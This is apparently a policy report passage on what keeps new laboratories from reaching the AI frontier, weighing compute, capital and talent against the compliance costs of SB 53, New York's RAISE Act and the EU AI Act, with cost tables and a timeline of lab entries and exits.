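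Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the leading laboratories in the near term. The Information's account of a panel with executives from companies that rent out AI chips called capital, rather than computing, the primary bottleneck. Both can be true if money is easy to raise for some firms and hard for others. Anthropic, which had fast-growing sales and suppliers with strong credit, raised a record $81.3 billion in its share offering in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. Some new laboratories have raised billions before selling anything, but even $2 billion is less than a twentieth of the price of a one-gigawatt site.

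### Talent

Few people have led the training of a frontier model, and in 2025 hiring them became unusually expensive. That June, Meta paid about $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its new superintelligence laboratory. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted about $250 million over four years. A Meta executive told staff that only a few senior people were getting offers as large as Altman described. The value of such packages often depends on the share price.

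How fast the talent barrier rose is harder to measure, because there is no good public data series on researchers' pay like the one for compute. Anthropic's $3.15 billion covers everyone from researchers to office staff. For a newcomer with few customers, researchers probably make up a larger share of the budget than Anthropic's accounts suggest. Cottier and colleagues put research staff, counting their equity, at 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4.

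A newcomer's shares are also a less certain form of pay, since they may become worthless, while Anthropic can now offer shares that trade on a stock exchange. Tradable shares may not keep employees for long, though, because anyone who sells enough of them can afford to leave and found a company.

Talent is a route into frontier AI as well as a barrier, because many researchers have left established labs to start their own. They take much of their know-how with them, though not their employer's data centres, and California does not enforce most non-compete agreements. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and helped found Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left at the end of that year to start AMI Labs.

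Incumbents can also hire people back from new labs. Meta hired Daniel Gross, Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, in mid-2025 and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, that October. Two other Thinking Machines co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A large company can weaken a challenger by hiring its staff without buying the business, as Microsoft did with Inflection in 2024. Coding such cases simply as failed entry would miss that the founders had attractive jobs to go to.

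### Following gets cheaper while leading gets dearer

Capabilities that were new a year ago are now cheap to buy. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost at which any model reached a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. On one exam of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from 30 cents a question to $0.0004 in under 18 months. These are the costs of using a model, and the cost of training one need not fall at the same rate.

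Open models help a newcomer more directly. Their developers publish the weights, so a startup can build on one instead of training its own from scratch. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A startup can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This is a cheap way to get closer to the leader, but it requires a stronger model to learn from.

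Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap itself will shrink. They start from a formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the compute used in training, and 1.7 is a floor that more compute cannot lower. Each doubling of compute cuts the part above the floor by only about 10%.

The "meek" developer in their model spends $1,000 on training, which buys 10^20 FLOP at the start, and never raises its budget. Each year better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 and better algorithms multiply the effect by 2.8, so its effective compute still grows 3.92-fold. The leader starts with the same $1,000 but also raises its spending 3.57-fold every year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. After t years, the difference in loss is:

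Gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap peaks at about 0.20 after just over three years and then narrows. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader by then spends more than 300,000 times as much as its rival. With an older estimate of how loss responds to compute, the gap peaks only after about a decade.

The argument assumes that both developers train on the same fixed body of human text, where there is less and less left to learn. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now rely on heavily and in which a model learns by trial and error and can go beyond what people have written. The paper's data are also mixed. The best models in a fixed low price range caught up with the best models overall on a multiple-choice exam, but when models were compared by size, the gap appeared to stay constant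 or even grow.

Even if capabilities converge, the leader may earn most of the money first. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level of performance initially falls by about 66% per quarter, perhaps because developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. At that rate, a follower four months behind would reach the same level after its price had fallen by about 75%.

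A newcomer with a better algorithm might not need to follow the leading laboratories, but it would have to act before they copied it. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a comparable one by January 2025. Ideas spread just as quickly from small laboratories to large ones, which already have the computing power to exploit them. A newcomer that needed a gigawatt site to do the same would wait a year or two for someone to build it.

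### How the barriers feed one another

Investors back founders whose earlier work they know. The money lets those founders reserve chips years ahead, and the chips attract researchers who want to run large experiments, which reassures the next investors. The reverse can happen when a well-known founder leaves. The next round of funding may shrink, the laboratory may reserve fewer chips, and more researchers may leave. Someone who looks only at the outcome will see a company that could not afford computing and miss that the trouble began with the founder's departure.

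This makes it hard to divide responsibility even among the barriers unrelated to safety law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newcomer has a 30% chance of success with chips, money and researchers, and no chance if any of them is missing. Removing any one lowers that chance by 30 percentage points, so the three separate effects add up to 90 points, three times the original chance. The Shapley method would assign 10 points to each, but only because it splits a shared loss evenly when the causes play identical roles.

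Regulation can also make it harder for a newcomer to borrow, so a regulatory barrier can look like a capital barrier. Epoch AI lists changes in regulation among the uncertainties for which lenders to a young company would ordinarily want a higher return. If lenders charge a newcomer more because they fear a safety law, its accounts will show the extra cost as interest, and if they refuse to lend, it will look to outsiders as if the company ran out of money.

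Regulation accounts for some of the price of computing. Epoch AI notes that a data-centre site with permits and a finished grid connection is worth far more to a developer than an empty plot. But the rules behind those permits concern land and electricity rather than AI, so a study of SB 53 should count their cost as part of the compute barrier.

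## How large are the costs of compliance beside those other costs?

Leading developers spend billions of dollars a year, mostly on computing. Published estimates of what one developer would pay for the paperwork and testing required by a frontier safety law range from about $34,000 to about $1.5 million. None is based on the accounts of a company that has complied, and several come from people who were arguing for or against the laws.

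### Where the estimates come from

In June 2025, when New York's RAISE Act was still a bill, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had leading language models read it and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The first-year estimates range from about half of a full-time job to more than one.

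Rinehart had tried the method three months earlier, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and compared their answers with official estimates for three other rules. The table gives the hours for the first year.

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
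| California rules on automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| US Commerce Department's survey of AI developers | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that officials probably underestimate the compliance burden. ChatGPT's first-year estimates give that conclusion little support, though all three models' estimates for later years were higher than the officials'. The article also puts the cost of AI rules in the billions of dollars, but that total is for California's privacy rules, which could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses.

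The Commerce Department's survey is the closest official comparison, since it would have carried out the quarterly reporting under President Biden's executive order. In its Federal Register proposal (2024), the department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. Rinehart divided the hours by 15 to get 333 per company. If only five companies had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each, which is close to Claude's answer.

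Three trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, thought a company might pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Official estimates of paperwork have been unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found one estimate too low by up to $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

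The department also certified that its rule would have no significant effect on small entities, because only well-resourced companies could pass the thresholds. But its definition of a small business allowed up to $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could meet that definition, and such companies matter most for entry.

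For Europe, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the most detailed figures. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, priced the duties in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP it assumed:

- five extra staff for three months of internal tests, at San Francisco salaries (€362,500)
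- outside evaluators at $3,000 a day, with a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation (€101,162)
- documentation and a quality management system (€360,000)

These add up to about €820,000. For a model at 10^26 FLOP, with longer tests and a 90% chance of a second evaluation, the total is about €1.4 million. Compliance therefore costs only 1.7 times as much for a model that takes a hundred times as much computing, and falls from 1.34% to 0.07% of the developer's investment. These figures, which come from a supporter of regulation, fit the pattern that critics of regulation predict.

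The percentages also depend heavily on what counts as the investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips and other hardware, arguing that frontier developers often cannot rent enough of them. On that basis, compliance is 0.42% of the total investment at 10^25 FLOP, Europe's threshold for the fuller duties. For a startup that could rent its computing for $7 million, Heim and Koessler's estimate, compliance would equal about 2% of spending on computing and salaries, or about 15% of spending on computing alone.

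The final AI Act differs from that draft, and the Code of Practice gives no cost figure. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the Code's remark that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". It also cites an estimate by Germany's statistical office of roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but that estimate covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs, which are not specific to frontier models either.

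### What the hours come to in dollars

To convert Rinehart's hours into dollars, one needs a wage. California's impact assessment for its privacy rules used $100.61 an hour for lawyers, $42.67 for compliance officers and a blended rate of $56.40. The lawyers' wage gives the highest cost:

2,810 hours × $100.61 = $282,714

At the blended rate, the cost would be about $158,000. Anthropic spent about $34,300 a minute on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, based on the total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $283,000 equals about eight minutes of that spending.

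A newcomer has less money, so a fairer comparison is with an entrant that raises $1.03 billion in its first funding round. Rinehart's highest figure, $283,000, is 0.03% of that round. If investors would start to care at 5%, an arbitrary but reasonable threshold, compliance would have to cost $51.5 million, or about 180 times that figure.

The money from the round may have to last three years. Adding two more years at 1,600 hours a year brings the total to 6,010 hours and about $605,000. That cost would have to be 85 times higher to reach 5% of the round. If the company sent all the work to outside lawyers at $1,000 an hour, it would pay about $6 million, or 0.6% of the round.

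The next table applies the same test to the other estimates. It prices hours at the lawyers' wage and converts euros at the late-2023 rate.

| Rule | Source and method | Cost to one developer | Share of a $1.03 billion round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department survey, per year | Federal Register: the agency's total, divided among 15 companies | $34,000 | 0.003% |
| RAISE Act as a bill, first year | Rinehart: language models | $108,000–$283,000 | 0.01–0.03% |
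| Commerce Department survey, per year | Pundi X's chief executive: opinion | $570,000–$815,500 | 0.06–0.08% |
| Draft EU AI Act, per model | The Future Society: assumptions about staff and fees | $0.9 million–$1.5 million | 0.09–0.15% |

Rinehart's estimate is seriously weakened because language models generated the hours and nobody has checked them against a company's records. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's costs would be unpredictable, but it may show only that the models' estimates are unreliable.

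The other weakness is that the models were given an earlier version of New York's bill, which required regular outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the final law does not require them, so some of the hours are for work that companies won't have to do.

New York's final law also imposes costs that are missing from Rinehart's list. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the law includes a registration programme, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that large developers in New York and Illinois must pay assessments that fund the regulator. If ten developers equally funded an office with a hypothetical budget of $10 million a year, each would pay $1 million, more than three times Rinehart's highest figure.

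An independent entrant would not pay those assessments, or owe most of the other duties, until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, so for the American laws the 0.03% figure is probably too high for a newcomer with no sales. Compute thresholds also exempt the companies for which compliance would take the largest share of funds. A company for which $283,000 was 5% of its funds would have less than $6 million, and could not afford a $70 million run of 10^26 FLOP. Europe's threshold is a tenth as high, so it protects small companies less.

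### Delay

A $283,000 bill would deter only founders who expected to gain less than $283,000 by entering, and few billion-dollar ventures have an expected gain that small. The low cost of the paperwork itself therefore implies a small effect on entry. But a rule can also delay a developer or raise its cost of capital, and an estimate of working hours includes neither effect.

If the entrant spends its $1.03 billion evenly over two years, it spends about $9.9 million a week. If a rule delays its first model by four weeks, and it has no other useful work for its staff and chips, it spends nearly $40 million while it waits, which is 140 times Rinehart's highest estimate. A delay of just over five weeks would use up 5% of the round. An incumbent can keep selling its older models during a delay. It may lose more dollars than the entrant, but it is less likely to run out of money.

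The US state laws do not make developers wait for approval before releasing a model. The four weeks of outside testing that Europe's Code recommends can overlap with other work. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty. Meta's decision is evidence that rules can keep a model off a market, but European privacy law may have contributed to the uncertainty. Meta could also still sell or release its models elsewhere, and the case is weak evidence of what a company with one product would do.

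### Evaluation, security and audits

Testing and security requirements add more costs for newcomers than for incumbents if incumbents already do the work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) separates the cost of managing risks well from the cost of documenting it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. All developers would pay for the documentation, but only those whose risk management falls short of a high standard would also have to pay to improve it.

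When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the law as reasonable, but its claim has some independent support. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for practices relevant to each safety measure in the draft Code. The researchers did not judge whether the practices would satisfy the law, and a company's published policy is weaker evidence than an inspection would be.

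A newcomer would do some of this work without a law, because it would want to stop thieves from copying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It can also borrow from the frameworks its rivals have published. Security could still be the largest cost missing from the estimates. The Future Society's figures, for example, cover evaluations and documentation but not protecting a model's weights against a foreign intelligence service. If a regulator required that protection, complying could cost far more than any figure in the table.

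Audits are expensive partly because so few people can do them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to see confidential information about a company's models, security and decisions, and lists rapidly increasing the number of auditors among the most urgent challenges. Until there are more auditors, they may ration their time much as cloud providers ration chips, and a newcomer could have to wait behind established clients.

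The paper proposes four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest for frontier developers in general and the second-lowest for those closest to the state of the art. It describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. A newcomer would therefore face a lighter audit while catching up and a heavier one once it had caught up.

There is no published price for an Illinois audit. At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, 100 days of an auditor's time would cost $300,000. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must pay for an audit, and $300,000 is small for them. Auditors must be competent and free of conflicts of interest, which narrows the choice.

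Some developers might pay for audits without a legal requirement. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) discusses how insurers or investors could force AI companies to accept audits. Miles Brundage, who founded the institute and is lead author of the auditing paper, has an obvious interest in that forecast. If it is right, the law adds only the difference in cost between the audit it requires and the one investors would have demanded anyway.

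### Liability and the price of capital

Fines are probably the smaller part of a developer's legal exposure. New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is about 0.1% of the entrant's funding round. The June 2025 bill would have fined developers 5% of the computing cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones, which Rinehart estimated at $5 million to $15 million. A lawsuit after a serious accident could cost far more than either. A developer that had published a safety framework and then ignored it might find it harder to deny negligence, and Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases similarly after the fact.

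It's unclear whether liability hurts incumbents or startups more. An incumbent has more users who might be harmed and more money for a court to award, while a startup's shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. But losing insurance could hurt startups more. Insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests. If insurers do exclude these risks, Anthropic can pay large claims from its own cash, but a startup may lose customers who require their suppliers to be insured.

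Investors may also pay less for a company when they cannot tell what the law will require. Tyler Fields (2026) made this argument for NetChoice, a technology trade association, in *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315*. Fields claimed that unknown audit costs and penalties would create "a significant discount on expected returns" and that startups would suffer most, but offered no data. The claim about startups is also weaker because the enacted audit duty starts only after a company has become large.

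A modest discount would still matter more than all the paperwork. If investors valued the entrant 5% lower because of a law, it would raise $51.5 million less for the same shares. A discount of that size would be hard to detect, because investors may disagree by far more than 5% about the value of a company without a product. Buhl and colleagues accept that well-resourced developers can bear legal uncertainty more easily. They also point out that precise rules are usually cheaper to follow and give more certainty than open-ended standards, though badly written rules can force developers to do pointless work.

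### Open weights

A newcomer can win users quickly by publishing its model's weights, and other newcomers can then build on the model. A rule that discouraged such releases would hurt both the publisher and those who build on its work. Existing laws do not ban these releases. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier draft of the California law, explains that large developers would have the same transparency and reporting duties whether or not they published their weights. Those duties may be harder to meet for an open model, because the developer cannot see how other people run their copies or withdraw those copies after an accident.

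Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that the Commerce Department's proposed survey could burden open-source projects. Later evidence from Europe is indirect. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the AI Act and found them rare in every type of repository. Most pages that mentioned the Act claimed compliance or passed responsibility to users, and some said the Act did not apply because the model was not general-purpose.

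Those findings suggest that the Act has not greatly changed how developers describe the models they share. They cannot show whether the Act changed which models developers shared, since a withheld model would have no page on the site. Most models on the site are also far too small for the frontier duties to apply.

### When a rule helps a newcomer

Anthropic has argued that transparency duties should apply only to the largest developers, to spare startups the burden. Such a rule imposes a cost on incumbents but not entrants, the opposite of a barrier to entry in Stigler's sense. But if $283,000 is too little to deter a newcomer, charging that amount to a company of Anthropic's size would not do much to help newcomers enter either. A duty that slowed the release of leading models could help them more, because it would give them extra weeks to catch up.

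Shared standards may be worth more to a newcomer than exemptions. A bank considering buying from an unknown laboratory has little evidence to judge it by, but may already trust Google. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to make people more confident about investing in AI and using it in high-stakes work, and a company without a track record would gain most from that. Buhl and colleagues add that templates and industry standards would make documentation cheaper. In Europe, signing the Code may bring fewer audits and less friction with the regulator, according to Muller and Teilhard De Chardin's *GPAI Code of Practice*.

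These benefits are as speculative as the discount that Fields describes. Nobody has shown that a frontier startup won a customer or raised money on better terms because it complied with a safety law. A newcomer could also get an audit voluntarily, so the law helps only to the extent that it creates a standard or supply of auditors that would not otherwise exist.

For an entrant that raises a billion dollars, paperwork and testing would cost 5% of the round only if the true cost were more than 30 times the highest estimate in the table. The comparison does not rule out a cost that large from delay or a higher price of capital, since a five-week wait or a 5% discount would be enough. Either would also be hard to find in the company's accounts, because the delay would appear as rent and salaries, and the discount as a smaller funding round.

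## Do the dates when labs entered, stalled or left fit a regulatory explanation?

If safety law were the main barrier to new laboratories, founders would start fewer of them, or investors would pay less for stakes in them, once the laws became likely. The drop would be larger among laboratories planning models big enough for the laws to cover than among other AI companies. Laboratories with plenty of money, chips and researchers would stall after the laws but not before. Some would hold back finished models while their chips sat unused, and at least a few of the founders who gave up would blame the law.

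The last stage of entry is matching the leaders. To date it, this report uses a test from the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), which counts a laboratory as having a frontier model once one of its models reaches the top five of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index combines scores on tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The table lists the main entries and exits alongside the laws in force at the time.

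| Date | Entry or exit | Law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Elon Musk starts xAI | None for frontier developers in Europe or the US |
| March 2024 | Microsoft hires Inflection's leaders | US order requires reports on the largest models |
| June 2024 | Amazon hires Adept's leaders; Ilya Sutskever co-founds Safe Superintelligence | EU signs the AI Act; California debates an earlier bill, SB 1047 |
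| August 2024 | Google hires Character.AI's founders; xAI's Grok-2 reaches the top three of a leaderboard | As in June |
| February–March 2025 | Thinking Machines and Reflection AI launch publicly | Trump has revoked the US order |
| Late 2025 | David Silver starts Ineffable Intelligence; Yann LeCun leaves Meta to start AMI Labs | European duties apply; California has passed SB 53 |
| July 2026 | Thinking Machines releases Inkling; Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1 | European duties and SB 53 apply |
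| August 2026 | Jeff Dean and others leave Google to start Discovery Loop | The EU's AI Office can now fine developers |
| October 2026 | Reflection releases Beam | As in August |

### The exits of 2024

Three well-known laboratories lost their leaders to large companies within six months in 2024, before any broad frontier AI law was in force. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in a single round in 2023. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of its staff. In June Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, which was building software agents. In August Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to start the chatbot company Character.AI.

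Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have required a lot of effort to raise money for its models. Character.AI said that many more pre-trained models had become available since it started, so it would build partly on other companies' models. Inflection turned to selling its technology to businesses. None of the three blamed a safety law, but this is only weak evidence that such laws weren't a factor, because companies choose flattering explanations and founders leaving for Microsoft or Google had little reason to start a political argument.

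These three exits happened within six months, when the only American rule for frontier developers was a duty to report, so a similar cluster in 2026 would not by itself show that SB 53 was driving laboratories out. To support a regulatory explanation, there would have to be more exits than the market produced without the laws, or exits of a different kind. So far there have been fewer. By early December 2026, none of the newer laboratories in the table had sold itself or lost its whole leadership, although FutureSearch notes a Financial Times report that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it.

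xAI's success in the same period shows how much outcomes varied under one set of rules. xAI and Inflection were both American, and both had more than a billion dollars and access to thousands of chips. Grok-2 reached the top three five months after Inflection's leaders left. Differences in law cannot explain why one succeeded and the other gave up. Musk's willingness to keep paying is a better candidate.

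The check is imperfect because people could already anticipate new laws. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, after all three deals. But SB 1047 would have covered only models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train, and Adept, at least, was far below that scale.

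### Founding and funding since the laws

Labs at the earliest stage of entry kept raising money after the laws arrived. FutureSearch estimates that Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion, Reflection $4.6 billion, Thinking Machines $2 billion, Ineffable $1.1 billion and AMI Labs $1.03 billion. The total for Safe Superintelligence is uncertain because it includes a $5 billion investment from Nvidia that the companies have not itemised. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's fundraising at $7 billion in August. The figure for Thinking Machines excludes another Nvidia investment of unknown size.

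Reflection raised money both before and after California enacted SB 53. Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, started the company in early 2024. It launched publicly in March 2025 with $130 million at a valuation of $555 million, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet big on new superintelligent AI startups*. In October 2025, the month after the governor signed SB 53, it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. In March 2026, two months after the law took effect, it reportedly raised about $2.5 billion more at a valuation of $25 billion. Investors would probably not have tripled the valuation if they had expected SB 53 to keep Reflection out of the frontier.

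AMI Labs and Ineffable are even better cases because their founders already knew about the European duties and SB 53. Each raised more than a billion dollars in spring 2026 without a product. Discovery Loop launched on 5 August 2026, three days after the AI Office gained the power to fine developers. Its first funding round was hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios. The company aims to automate machine-learning experiments, so it may never build a general-purpose model.

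Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs many such companies, counts more than 40 new research-led laboratories that have raised $40 billion in total, most of it in the latest year. Funding on this scale rules out a collapse in investment due to regulation, but not a modest loss. By Radical's figures, financing for these companies has been doubling every two quarters, so a 5% reduction caused by regulation would be too small to notice.

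The laws might also have changed what kinds of laboratories people start. AMI Labs is working on "world models", which predict how an environment will change rather than the next word in a text. A model that cannot generate language might fall outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model. But the founders give scientific reasons for the choice, and LeCun had argued for this approach for years before the AI Act covered general-purpose models.

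### Training a first model

Thinking Machines launched in February 2025 and took 17 months to release Inkling, its first model trained from scratch. xAI had reached the top three in the same amount of time. Inkling scored 41 points on the version of the index then in use, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). The leading models scored about 60.

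A new laboratory therefore achieved less with seventeen months of work in 2026 than in 2024, and either regulation or rising training costs can explain the difference. Two laws applied by July 2026. But the cost of the largest training runs had also risen about fivefold since Grok-2, if it kept growing at the rate Cottier and colleagues estimated, about 2.4 times a year.

The size of Inkling helps to separate the two. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) gives the model 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. The programmer Simon Willison adds that it trained on 45 trillion tokens, the fragments into which developers divide text and other data (Willison (2026), in *Inkling*). A common approximation is six operations per active parameter per token:

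6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about a ninth of the American threshold. Inkling would come under SB 53 only if later stages of training used eight times as much computing as the main run. Thinking Machines probably didn't keep the model small to avoid the law, since a company doing that would have little reason to stop so far below the threshold. Europe's fuller duties start at 10^25 FLOP, so they probably did apply, and Thinking Machines released the model anyway.

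Paperwork does not seem to have delayed Inkling much. Willison found its model card much shorter than those he was used to from American labs, with almost nothing of interest about the training data. The short documents may mean that compliance was easy or that it was incomplete, but either way they took little time to write.

Money for the main training run cannot have been the obstacle for Thinking Machines. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the run would cost about $8 million, less than half a per cent of what the company had raised, though experiments and later training would add to that. Large amounts of computing power were harder to get. Nvidia agreed in March 2026 to supply the company with at least a gigawatt of chips, but FutureSearch reports that deployment is not due until early 2027.

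In November 2026 Thinking Machines released its next model, Inkling 2 Small, with closed weights and planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside testers had finished (Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026)). Customers could use the model in the meantime. The delay was safety-related, but it followed from the company's own policy, so it was not clearly caused by the law.

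Reflection's dates fit a regulatory explanation best. According to FutureSearch, it had aimed to release its first large model in early 2026. It missed that target just as SB 53 took effect. In August the White House exempted open-weight American models from pre-release security reviews, and Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October. FutureSearch's forecaster describes the review as a "policy blocker" that would have counted against an early release without the exemption.

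But Reflection's main supply of training chips came online only in June. If Beam had been finished and waiting for permission, Reflection could have released it in August. Reflection also had a strong reason not to delay a finished model, because it pays SpaceX roughly $150 million a month for those chips. A late start on training explains the October date better, although the exemption may have reassured investors.

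### Far below the leaders

No lab that launched in 2024 or later had passed FutureSearch's top-five test by October 2026. The next table gives scores on two versions of the index. Each column uses a different mix of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Version 4.3, October 2026 | Version 5, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring model | 58 | 58 (on 27 October) |
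| Best model with published weights | 46 (Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | 46 (Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Reflection's Beam | 30 | About 18 |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small | 26 | 13 |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling | 25 | n/a |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | Not yet released | 31 |
| Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable, AMI Labs | No model | No model |

The version 4.3 figures come from FutureSearch, which puts the top five between 54 and 58. For version 5, the highest score comes from Artificial Analysis (2026) and Beam's score comes from FutureSearch.

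These scores can appear to show a collapse when only the tests have changed. Inkling scored 41 in July and 25 in October, but the model was the same. Comparing gaps between models instead of scores does not solve the problem. In April 2026, on version 4.0, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 54, six points behind GPT-5.5. In June, on version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at 42, 13 points behind GPT-5.5. The gap more than doubled though neither model had changed. Because this happened between the start of SB 53 and the start of European enforcement, it could be mistaken for an effect of regulation.

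Within one version, the newcomers are catching up in places. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports an 18-point gain over Inkling-Small, enough to match a fast, cheap model from Google. The new model also uses about four times as many output tokens per task, so part of the gain comes from using more compute to answer.

A laboratory with low scores may not have been trying to lead. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company promotes Inkling as a model customers can adapt and never presented it as the strongest. Thinking Machines also used data from an open Chinese model in the last phase of training. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection advertises Beam as needing fewer tokens to finish a task, and that Beam trails the top Chinese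 models on a test of command-line work. A company may choose a niche because it prefers it or because the frontier has become too expensive, and its marketing will sound the same in both cases.

### What founders and investors blame

People who fund these laboratories worry mostly about computing. Radical Ventures says the real constraint is guaranteed access to chips for several years, and that capital is no longer the main difficulty. The key risks it lists are cheap copies and open models, the cost of the next round of computing, leaders who keep moving ahead, a shortage of buyers for the company, and revenue too small for the valuation, but not safety law. In November 2025, after the European duties had begun and California had passed SB 53, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* said that computing, data and tolerance for long losses favour incumbents.

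Radical has a reason to sound optimistic in public because it wants founders to bring it deals. An investor who thought a law would ruin these companies would probably not say so. Still, the firm was frank about other ways to lose money, and it expects most of the laboratories to fall short of the frontier.

Competition law is the only legal risk Radical discusses. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired people and licensed technology from companies instead of buying the companies, which can avoid a full merger review. Radical warns that regulators are looking harder at such deals. Investors may hesitate to fund a laboratory if they cannot sell it to a large technology company when it struggles. That would be a regulatory barrier unrelated to safety rules, and a study that coded every legal obstacle as "regulation" would attribute it to the wrong law.

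### Which barrier was slack?

Comparing labs that lacked different resources gives better evidence than counting how many labs entered. If a lab had plenty of one resource and still stalled, a shortage of that resource did not cause the stall.

Meta had capital and computing power, but its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, four months before the first European duties applied. That summer it began an expensive hiring campaign, and by July 2026 its Muse Spark 1.1 model had scored 51 on version 4.1 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories above 50, up from two in early June. Meta thus stalled before the laws applied and recovered while they were in force. It seems to have lacked either talent or good management, and it could afford to fix either.

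Meta's return is evidence against the idea that the laws stop every company from reaching the frontier, but it is little evidence about whether they stop newcomers. Meta already had lawyers, a safety framework and enormous revenue. A law that protected established companies would have protected Meta too, so Meta's return is consistent with the entrenchment claim.

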